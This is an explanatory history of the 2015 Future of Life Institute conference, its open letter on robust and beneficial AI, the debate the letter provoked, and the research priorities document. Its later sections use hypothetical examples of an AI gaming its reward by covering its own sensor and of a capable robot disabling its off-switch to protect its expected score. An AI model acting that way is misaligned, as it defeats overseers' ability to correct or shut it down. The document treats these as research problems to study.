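# The 2015 AI research priorities open letter and the first Future of Life Institute grants

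## AI safety research before 2015 and the Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Boston, brought about 80 people to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of artificial intelligence. The meeting produced a list of research problems and an open letter asking for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The entrepreneur Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million to fund such research, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 grants, most of them to academics. Few university computer scientists had worked on the subject until then, and many more do now. The grants came before this growth, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it.

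*AI safety research* is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, now or when they are far more capable. One part of it, *value alignment*, means making an AI system's goals match what people want. A machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do damage if the instructions leave out something people care about.

Some other terms come from philanthropy. A *request for proposals* is a funder's public call for research projects, which states the subject, the rules and the judging criteria. FLI issued one in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy (the program's second funder, now called Coefficient Giving) called it the first formal one in the field. *Field-building* is spending meant to bring people, institutions and legitimacy to a research subject, in addition to the papers it funds. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and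 what would have happened without the grant. For example, in 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for FLI's general costs, though it thought it fairly likely that other donors would otherwise have supplied most or all of what FLI needed. If so, FLI's budget would have been about the same without the grant, and the grant's effect would depend on what those donors did with the money they kept.

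### Who worked on the subject before 2015

Academics in AI had looked into these questions once before and had come away fairly calm. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including some of the best-known researchers of the day. After months of e-mail and telephone calls, the panel met at Asilomar, in California, at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly for its beauty and partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA.

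One of the panel's three subgroups considered the fear that people would lose control of AI. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that its members were sceptical of both an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves, and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention back to nearer problems. The other two subgroups dealt with nearer problems, such as privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. The lack of alarm was partly due to the state of the science, as the chairs wrote that AI researchers openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

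Yet even the sceptical subgroup agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification was later listed first among the computer science topics in FLI's request for proposals. In 2015, FLI thus offered to fund part of the research that a panel of leading AI researchers had called for six years earlier, although the panel did not share FLI's fears. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced Stanford University's plan to study the effects of AI over a century back to the panel's work in 2008–09.

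Researchers who focused on the risk of losing control of AI worked mostly outside computer science departments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, applied mathematics and formal logic to questions about machines smarter than people. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied a range of threats to humanity, including AI. The newer Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had a similar remit.

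AI safety research had little funding before 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that FHI had a budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013 and that MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. Not all of FHI's money went to AI. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, counts only the relevant share of each organisation's work and estimates $1.75 million for the two together in 2014, which it treats as nearly all of the field's funding. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) puts the number of people working full-time on alignment in mid-2014 at fewer than five. A year later, MIRI's own research team had three members.

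These figures depend on what counts as AI safety research. The estimate on AI Impacts covers projects that aimed explicitly at AI safety, or that people in the field regarded as doing so. It leaves out the many computer scientists who worked on verification, transparency or control for other reasons. A professor who had spent years proving programs correct would therefore enter the count by taking an FLI grant in 2015 to continue the same work. Some of the growth after 2015 may be existing work newly classified as AI safety, so a rise in the total does not by itself show that the grants changed what anyone worked on.

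Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, was the most detailed statement of the worry. As Open Philanthropy summarised his argument, a machine about as capable as a person could very quickly be followed by one far more capable. The result could be an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests, and it could cause human extinction without malice. In Bostrom's examples, the machine understands its task, and the harm comes from thoroughly pursuing a badly specified goal. An AI with the goal of maximising a paperclip factory's output turns the Earth into paperclips, then begins converting the rest of the universe. Another, set to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), converts the Solar System, including its people, into computing equipment.

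Open Philanthropy took the argument seriously but listed several steps that are open to dispute. The machine has to be an agent, which predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses among them by some score, and it has to be competent across a very wide range of subjects. Narrower software that analyses papers and suggests experiments might arrive first and radically change the situation. Rapid improvement is also uncertain, since chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Despite these doubts, Open Philanthropy considered the risk plausible and the stakes enormous, which was enough to justify preparing for it.

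### Why most academics kept away

Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, explained to the Puerto Rico audience why the mood among AI researchers had changed. His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, are the best evidence of how the change looked from inside the profession. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI, and that researchers had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Their own machines gave them little cause for alarm. Robots could not really see or hear, so researchers working on planning, search and reasoning had for decades assumed that somebody else would supply a description of the robot's surroundings.

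Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned about value alignment. He at first guessed that they had strong reasons they hadn't bothered to explain, perhaps based on the distinction between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool, which only answers questions. He abandoned this guess as he got to know the AI community better and heard, among other things, reports from the Puerto Rico conference. He concluded that no existing field, academic or otherwise, had the relevant expertise. If he was right, the experts' silence was weak evidence that they had examined the problem and dismissed it.

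Open Philanthropy had also looked for good counter-arguments by writing to senior computer scientists and attending the conference. It found most of the published ones unconvincing. It thought many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile feelings, which was not Bostrom's argument. Open Philanthropy was already inclined to enter the field, and a sceptic might have judged the same replies more favourably. Still, its assessment fits Selman's recollection that the profession had reacted to the tone of the warnings. MIRI's research agenda probably did not help, because it drew on formal logic and philosophy and placed little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that was then transforming AI. A machine learning researcher would have found few places to begin.

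According to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently by January 2015 because of progress and investment in AI. Machine perception had begun to work. Neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that many researchers had dropped, succeeded once they had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on an unprecedented scale. Some interest in safety would probably have come from this progress alone, so any estimate of what the conference and the grants achieved has to exclude it.

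### The conference

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology. FLI had almost no professional staff. An unpaid board and volunteers ran it, and several of them also had full-time jobs or were studying for degrees.

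The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old, but its organising committee for the conference included Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year before. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the standard AI textbook, were also members. Their involvement probably did as much as the programme to reassure academics about attending.

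Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) dates the conference to 2–5 January, while an attendee's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) gives 3–5 January. The timetable in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains the difference. Guests arrived in San Juan on Friday the 2nd for an evening reception, the talks began on Saturday morning, and everyone left after lunch on Monday the 5th. The official count of 79 participants matches the number of names under the group photograph. Tallinn alone paid for the meeting, according to FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 5 per cent of it on conferences, mainly this one, so the meeting cannot have cost much more than $145,000.

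FLI admitted no journalists and ran the meeting under what it called Chatham House Rules, meaning that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without that person's permission. This was meant to let participants speak candidly, so that a professor could speculate about superintelligent machines without being quoted in the press. It also limited the historical record to the timetable, the slides that speakers agreed to release, and the recollections of people who mostly had a stake in the meeting's success.

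Only one of the five sessions dealt directly with the danger that Bostrom had described. Saturday began with survey talks on the conference's four themes: Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when human-level AI might arrive, and Russell on the long-term future. The late-afternoon session covered jobs and the distribution of wealth. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke on building human-level AI. Monday's session covered law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. On both full days, the organisers set aside more than two hours after lunch, listed in the timetable as free play and breakout sessions on the beach.

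The Sunday afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI were on the panel with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Six years earlier, Selman had helped report that AI researchers were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. He now said that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had not agreed on what to do about it. He doubted that the biologists' example would carry over, because their experiments had posed immediate dangers that physical containment had done much to address, whereas face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed the same autonomy that a weapon would. He thought it more promising to build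 safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate module that monitors a running program.

The conference brought together people who seldom met. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, then the presidents of AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, as well as Google's general counsel and researchers from MIRI and FHI. It also includes three doctoral students, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who would each lead a funded project within the year. Of the 37 people whose projects FLI chose that summer, 13 appear in the photograph from San Juan, so the competition reached well beyond the guest list.

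MIRI's representative expected to spend the conference weekend answering objections. MIRI reported that July that he instead met "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them together. MIRI published this just before a fundraising drive, and it had obvious reasons to present its old concern as newly respectable. Participants could also agree that challenges lay ahead while disagreeing about nearly everything else, and Selman's slides suggest that they did. Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons at the University of Denver, drew a milder conclusion, telling the university's Josef Korbel School that AI brought many benefits, but that "we also have to balance how much power we're giving over to this".

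Open Philanthropy, which also attended, provided the closest thing to an outside assessment, though by then it had helped fund the grants. Its staff found that the meeting had drawn prominent people with no previous record of interest in AI safety, and that many of them seemed to take the issue more seriously afterwards, though nobody surveyed the participants before and after. The organisers made stronger claims. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. Tegmark, who had organised the event, told donors in his president's message for the annual report that he was delighted to have helped "the beneficial AI movement go mainstream".

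In the same report, the Future of Life Institute claimed three big results for the meeting: the open letter, which had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year; the priorities document, a list of research problems that became the basis for the request for proposals; and Musk's gift. MIRI explained the gift by saying that the researchers' quick change of direction had impressed him, which would mean the conference helped cause the gift. But Musk had spoken publicly about the risks of advanced AI before he came to Puerto Rico, and he might have funded work on the subject without the meeting.

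## The open letter: its text, its signatories and its critics

FLI published the open letter on Sunday 11 January 2015, six days after its conference guests left Puerto Rico. In the FLI newsletter *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, Conn (2015) recalled that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed by the time it ended. FLI's founders wrote the letter with Stuart Russell and other AI researchers, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), and several of those researchers also signed it.

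### The text

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs and opens with a short history of the field. For about 20 years, researchers had concentrated on *intelligent agents*, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. They defined intelligence roughly as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Common mathematical methods, more data and faster computers had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation, walking robots and self-driving cars. Few researchers would have disputed any of this. Bostrom's argument also depends on machines that choose their own actions, and in the letter the leaders of the profession described such machines as the main focus of AI.

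The letter's next paragraph argues that once a technology leaves the laboratory, even a small improvement can be worth a great deal, and the profits pay for more research. The signatories saw a "broad consensus" that AI was progressing steadily, but did not forecast where it would lead or when. "Steadily" was a careful choice, since it suited both researchers who expected human-level machines within decades and those who expected never to see them. The signatories called the potential benefits huge, because civilisation is a product of human intelligence and AI might magnify that intelligence, and thought an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". The paragraph mentions danger only in half a sentence, where it recommends research on how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

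The signatories make their request in the third paragraph. They wrote that AI researchers had so far worked mostly on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose. A better learning algorithm counted as progress whatever anyone used it for. They recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained the phrase: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

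This explanation is narrower than the aim. A weapon that always hits its owner's chosen target does what its owner wants, but may leave other people much worse off. The letter does not specify who "we" are. The signatories partly made up for this by calling for economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and by attaching a list of research problems covering all these subjects. They ended by saying that the research was important and timely, and that there were concrete directions people could pursue immediately.

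They also cited AAAI's 2008–09 panel as a precedent. That panel had been sceptical of any large-scale loss of control, and both its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, signed the letter. AI researchers could therefore see the letter as the next step in their profession's own work without accepting the arguments in Bostrom's book.

### Why people who disagreed could sign

The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter. The signatories did not ask for a pause in AI development or for regulation. The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015) called it a "rather modest letter" and noted that an intelligence explosion came up only at the end of the attached list, with some doubt about whether one could happen.

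Selman, who had helped write the letter, told Popular Science that its purpose was to calm the hysteria about AI while raising more immediate problems (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). He gave the example of a mortgage company whose software breaks the law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He thought it reasonable to study how to stop systems from reaching their goals in unanticipated ways. He said a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us" and would have left the question to a few people, much as a few physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster.

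Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who thought the danger enormous, also signed the letter. Selman's description of the problem, in which a system reaches its goal in a way nobody anticipated, covers both the mortgage example and Bostrom's example of a factory that turns the Earth into paperclips. The two men disagreed about how likely the extreme case was and how soon it might come, but a person can think a disaster improbable and still want it studied.

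The University of Georgia's institute for AI found this combination of views in early 2015, when it e-mailed a short survey to its students, staff, alumni and associates. A little over 70 replied. About a third thought AI would at some point threaten human existence, while two thirds thought research into its possible harms was worth funding. Of the 11 current or former faculty members who replied, nine saw no existential threat and seven thought the research worthwhile, so at least five held both views. The institute called the survey unscientific, but the results suggest that most of those faculty members would not have supported a letter that required belief in the threat.

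FLI took a similarly open position in its FAQ, where it said it was unknown whether AI would turn out more like the internet, with large benefits and fairly small risks, or more like nuclear technology. Because the letter was so broad, a signature is limited evidence of what the signatory believed. It shows a willingness to call the research worthwhile in public, which was new for many academics, but it doesn't show that the signatory feared superintelligence or meant to work on the problem.

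### Who signed, and how many

On the day of publication, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk, reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. All three of CSER's founders signed. Three days after publication, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds of signatories. The University of Georgia's winter newsletter reported over 6,000, and AAAI's magazine reported nearly 7,000 when it printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue. The Future of Life Institute's annual report gave over 8,600 for the end of the year, and the letter's page on FLI's website showed 11,251 in 2026, so more than half of all the signatures came in the first few months.

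That page is dated 28 October 2015, which has misled some readers about when the letter appeared. FLI's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January. FLI relaunched its website that October, so the later date is probably when the page moved.

The totals are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers, because anyone could sign online. The magazine's editor found artists, filmmakers, teachers and health-care workers on the list. The 112 early signatories whose names the magazine printed are better evidence:

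- The scientific societies were there in force. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, signed, as did its former presidents Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, and Francesca Rossi, who led the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.
- From industry came DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever of Google, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.
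- Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, all signed. Their names gave the subject a standing in machine learning that MIRI could not have given it.
- Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were the names the public knew.

Staff from MIRI and from Bostrom's institute in Oxford also signed, but their names come well down the list. Seventeen of the 37 people whose projects FLI funded in July, including Russell, Dietterich, Rossi and Selman, are among the 112 early signatories.

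### The press

The letter contains no pledge, and its signatories wanted AI research to expand in a new direction, but many reporters treated it as a warning. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began his story for the technology site CNET with a "sociopathic supercomputer" and wrote that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* also had a pledge in its headline, and devoted its last paragraphs to Hawking's remark of the previous month that AI could end the human race. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the French news agency AFP, was calmer, but it credited the letter with concerns about autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control, which come from the attached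 list.

Popular Science was scathing about this coverage. It called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write it. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

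Then Musk announced his $10 million. In his video he spoke of scenarios where human civilisation never recovers, and Popular Science had to add a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The reporters had misread the letter, but they were partly right about the organisation behind it, which existed to reduce risks to humanity's survival and had Musk and Hawking on its advisory board. FLI was also happy to have the attention. Galef's announcement lists the BBC and CNET as sample coverage without complaint, whereas in the FAQ it published in October, FLI called the "alarmist media framing" hardly useful.

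### The objections and the replies

Most of the criticism in 2015 and 2016 was aimed at Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, and only indirectly at the letter. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a typical example from the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, objected that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had never worked substantially in AI. This is a fair reason to give their personal forecasts little weight, but it is a weaker objection to the letter, whose first 15 listed signatories all worked in AI.

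Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought the discussion harmful. In WIRED's *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (2015), he called talk of superintelligence "a distraction" from serious issues such as the truck drivers whom robots might replace. FLI answered in its FAQ that both subjects mattered, and that work on very capable systems had to begin early because it would probably take decades. The letter supports FLI, because its signatories had asked for research on economics and law as well as computer science. But Ng had a point, because public attention is limited. Several people who had been in Puerto Rico also told WIRED that the long-term questions were getting all the press.

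Others thought the concern was premature. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes a leading researcher who was no more worried about intelligent machines than about overpopulation on Mars. FLI replied that experts disagreed about how soon such machines would come, and that most of the AI researchers at its conference had put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50 per cent. People who accept an invitation to a conference on the future of AI are not a fair sample. The disagreement among experts was FLI's better argument, because it is enough to justify some early research.

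Etzioni was the most interesting critic because he had signed the letter. His main argument was that the popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a machine may be very good at solving problems and still have no will of its own. FLI, answering a similar question, pointed out that people already give AI systems a goal and leave them to find the method, because that is what they want the systems for. A system asked to reduce traffic in San Francisco by any means might close all the bridges from five to ten every morning, which would keep cars out of the city but defeat the purpose of the request. It could do this without will or malice, but only if it had the power to close bridges. Etzioni could therefore answer that people should withhold that power, and the dispute would then be about what people will in fact allow machines to do.

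By September 2016 Etzioni was arguing from his own survey that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Etzioni (2016), in *MIT Technology Review*, found no support in the data for predictions that it was on the foreseeable horizon, and complained that pessimists overlooked the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that Etzioni had criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, then used another survey to try to refute him. They thought he had not addressed the reasoning that made Bostrom's book influential. Etzioni later apologised for having quoted an anonymous personal attack on Bostrom, and reported that he and his critics agreed on three important matters. Etzioni, Dafoe and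 Russell could all endorse the 2015 letter, and two of them had signed it.

In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Moore Geist of Stanford University went further than Etzioni by writing that Bostrom was offering an unworkable solution to a problem that probably did not exist. But he agreed with Bostrom and Musk that it was time to take the ethical and policy questions about AI seriously, which is close to what the signatories had asked for.

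Dietterich and Horvitz, the second and third names on the letter, gave the fullest statement of the moderate view. Two weeks after the letter appeared, they wrote in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that new technologies naturally bring new anxieties. In October they developed their position in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), an article for computer scientists. They doubted that a machine could redesign itself into ever greater intelligence, because computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. Selman had made a similar case to Popular Science. Many problems grow so quickly in difficulty that a machine with vastly more computing power can solve only slightly larger ones. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged, however, that nobody had studied the possibility formally, and that a self-improving system might still make significant jumps in ability.

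They wanted computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer-term risks. The first two were programming errors and cyberattacks, including tampering with the data a system learns from. The third, which they named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, was that a machine would follow an instruction too literally, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and it drives at 125 miles an hour. The fourth was the transfer of control between a machine and a person, as when a pilot who has not been paying attention takes over from the autopilot. The fifth was the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. Their remedies included a separate layer of software that monitors a system's behaviour and intervenes when it departs from the designer's intentions, and machines that stop to ask what a person means.

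Dietterich and Horvitz observed that many stories of superintelligence out of control are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. So some of the research they wanted for cars was the same research Bostrom's followers wanted for far more capable machines. They added that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being especially intelligent, so slow progress is less reassuring. They also believed that computer scientists must keep investigating any possible loss of control, even if they judged the risk very small and far in the future. They disagreed with MIRI about priorities, and the disagreement mattered much more once there was money to divide.

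### Later letters and later positions

FLI's signatories asked for more than research when they agreed on the danger. In July 2015 FLI published a second letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to Conn, over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, among them Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig and Etzioni. AI researchers were therefore not generally reluctant to call for prohibitions. The January letter was mild because no stronger request about the long-term risks of AI would have had the support of all its signatories.

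The signatories went on disagreeing in public. When Musk warned American governors about AI in 2017, Toby Walsh, another early signatory and a professor in Sydney, called the remarks alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years. He was also reassured by the "healthy research community" already working on safeguards, the kind of research that he and Musk had both asked for two years before.

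In its later letters on AI, FLI asked for much more. In 2023 it called for a six-month halt to the training of advanced AI systems, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. FLI reported 134,015 signatures for the statement in 2026, about 12 times as many as for the 2015 letter. The 2015 letter did not require anyone to give anything up, since its signatories expected AI companies to carry on while researchers looked for ways to make their systems safe. Under the 2025 statement, companies would have to wait for that research to succeed.

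The early signatories later took different positions. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed the 2025 statement, but LeCun did not. He continued to argue that large language models, which had prompted most of the new alarm, would not lead to human-level intelligence. Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that he was forming a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control. Musk, whose company xAI was by then training some of the largest models in the world, said in February 2025 that he put the chance of annihilation at about 20 per cent.

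## The research priorities document

The open letter asked for research in general terms and left the details to the priorities document, which Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey drafted. Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and had worked at Google. The three thanked 17 people by name for comments, including Horvitz, Selman, Heather Roff and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The version that the Future of Life Institute circulated in January 2015 is dated the 23rd, twelve days after the letter. It has eight pages of text and cites more than 90 works.

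The introduction repeats much of the letter but defines "robust" more strictly. In the letter, "robust and beneficial" simply meant that AI systems do what we want. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark defined the two words separately, so that a beneficial system is good for society and a robust one has benefits that "are guaranteed". Engineers can seldom guarantee anything about a complicated machine, so this definition helps explain why mathematical proof takes up so much of the document.

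### Jobs, law and ethics

The short-term part begins with economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how this would affect wages and inequality. They also wanted research on policies for people who lost their work, such as apprenticeships, tax changes and a basic income. Some evidence comes from groups that have not needed to work, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many present-day citizens of Qatar. Because unemployment often brings unhappiness and isolation, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted to know what makes such groups flourish.

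"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses self-driving cars to illustrate the legal questions AI raises. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Most of the people saved would not know it, but the families of those killed would know whom to sue. The document also covers privacy, the definition of "meaningful human control" over weapons, and how a car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. It lists criteria for judging AI policies, including whether officials could check compliance and whether the policy would stifle desirable technology.

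The document discusses economics and law in its short-term part but not in its long-term part. This is a strange gap, because machines that surpassed people at most mental work would disrupt the economy far more than self-driving cars would.

### Four ways a system can fail

Most of the document concerns computer science. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided research on robust AI into four headings, each for a different kind of failure:

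- *Verification* is the problem of proving that a system has certain desired formal properties. The designer's question is "Did I build the system right?"
- *Validity* is the problem of ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences. The question is "Did I build the right system?"
- *Security* is the problem of preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system.
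- *Control* is the problem of giving people meaningful control over a system once it is running. The question is "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validity concerns whether those requirements match what people want. The document illustrates validity with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook.

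The designers of a cleaning robot might require it to collect as much dirt as possible without hitting anything. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Here φ might state that the floor is dry and the sensors work, and ψ is the requirement about dirt and collisions. Computer scientists have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. A robot is harder to verify because nobody can describe every house in advance. Its designers may have to settle for a proof that it acts correctly given the information it has.

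If a robot learns its rule from examples, the available guarantees are statistical: with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate will be no higher than ε. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats these results as being of limited use. Most of them assume that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, and even then the robot would need an impractical number of examples.

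The verified robot now empties its dust container onto the carpet, cleans up the same dirt, and starts again. It collects as much dirt as possible, as the designers required, but it fails on validity because the designers should have required a clean floor. A verified robot can also go wrong because φ is false, for instance if it skids on a wet floor and breaks a vase. No proof can show that the requirements themselves are good, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check them against.

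With a better requirement, the robot keeps the floor clean. But it obeys any command that arrives over the home's wireless network, and a burglar uses its camera to look round the flat. The robot's requirements match its owner's wishes, but it is not secure. Verification helps because many attacks exploit programming errors. The drafters expected verified systems to have far fewer flaws like Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software discovered in 2014. They could not promise complete safety, because a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and an attacker may find a way to break them.

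The designers secure the connection. Then a child spills a box of beads, and the robot starts to suck them up and ignores the stop button until it has finished the room. This is a failure of control, because the owner can see the mistake but cannot correct it in time. The beads also show another gap in the requirements. Designers will not foresee every such gap, so people need a way to intervene. The drafters mainly had vehicles and weapons in mind. They proposed research on how a self-driving car should hand over control to a person, and on which decisions in a mixed team of people and machines most need human judgement.

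### The same headings in the long term

The long-term part considers systems that learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. The document does not predict that anyone will build such systems, but argues that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible. It notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. A modest investment in research would therefore make sense, just as people buy home insurance without expecting a fire. The comparison justifies some spending, but research done decades early is less dependable than insurance because it may turn out to concern the wrong kind of machine. The case is stronger for research that is also useful in the short term.

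Verification is harder if a system can modify itself. The vacuum cleaner might be allowed to install new software only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on what it proves, so the old version must prove that the new one's proofs are reliable. If both use the same axioms, the robot must in effect prove that its own reasoning is sound. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule this out for any consistent formal system powerful enough to express ordinary arithmetic. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not know whether researchers could get round this obstacle, or whether other verification methods would meet a similar one.

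"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" includes most of what researchers now call value alignment under long-term validity. It calls for research on how learned concepts carry over to radically new situations. For example, a robot that has learned what dirt is in one flat might throw away a sculptor's clay in the next. The document also expresses doubt that anyone could write down everything people care about. Even a body of law is far too complicated to turn into a precise scoring rule, and a literal version would work badly because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly.

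Rewarding the system for good results is also risky, because a sophisticated system may manipulate the reward. The vacuum cleaner could cover its dirt sensor and get a perfect score. The document suggested *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring what an agent wants from its choices. The robot would watch how its owner tidies up and work out what she prefers. The document also listed some abstract problems under validity, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. MIRI was already working on several of these.

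In the short term, security is mainly about attackers outside the system. For very capable systems, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" adds the possibility of an attack from within. If researchers have not solved validity and control, they might need "containers" in which to run systems whose behaviour could be harmful elsewhere. The paper suggests that a container for every possible system might be too hard to build, and that it might be easier to design a container together with the system it has to hold.

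Control changes most, because a system that plans ahead may have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, which an ordinary vacuum cleaner does not. Suppose a far more capable cleaning robot expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off, and it estimates a 30 per cent chance of being switched off. Its expected score is 7. If it can disable the switch and lose half a point, its expected score rises to 9.5, so it disables the switch. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it cannot pursue its goal while it is off.

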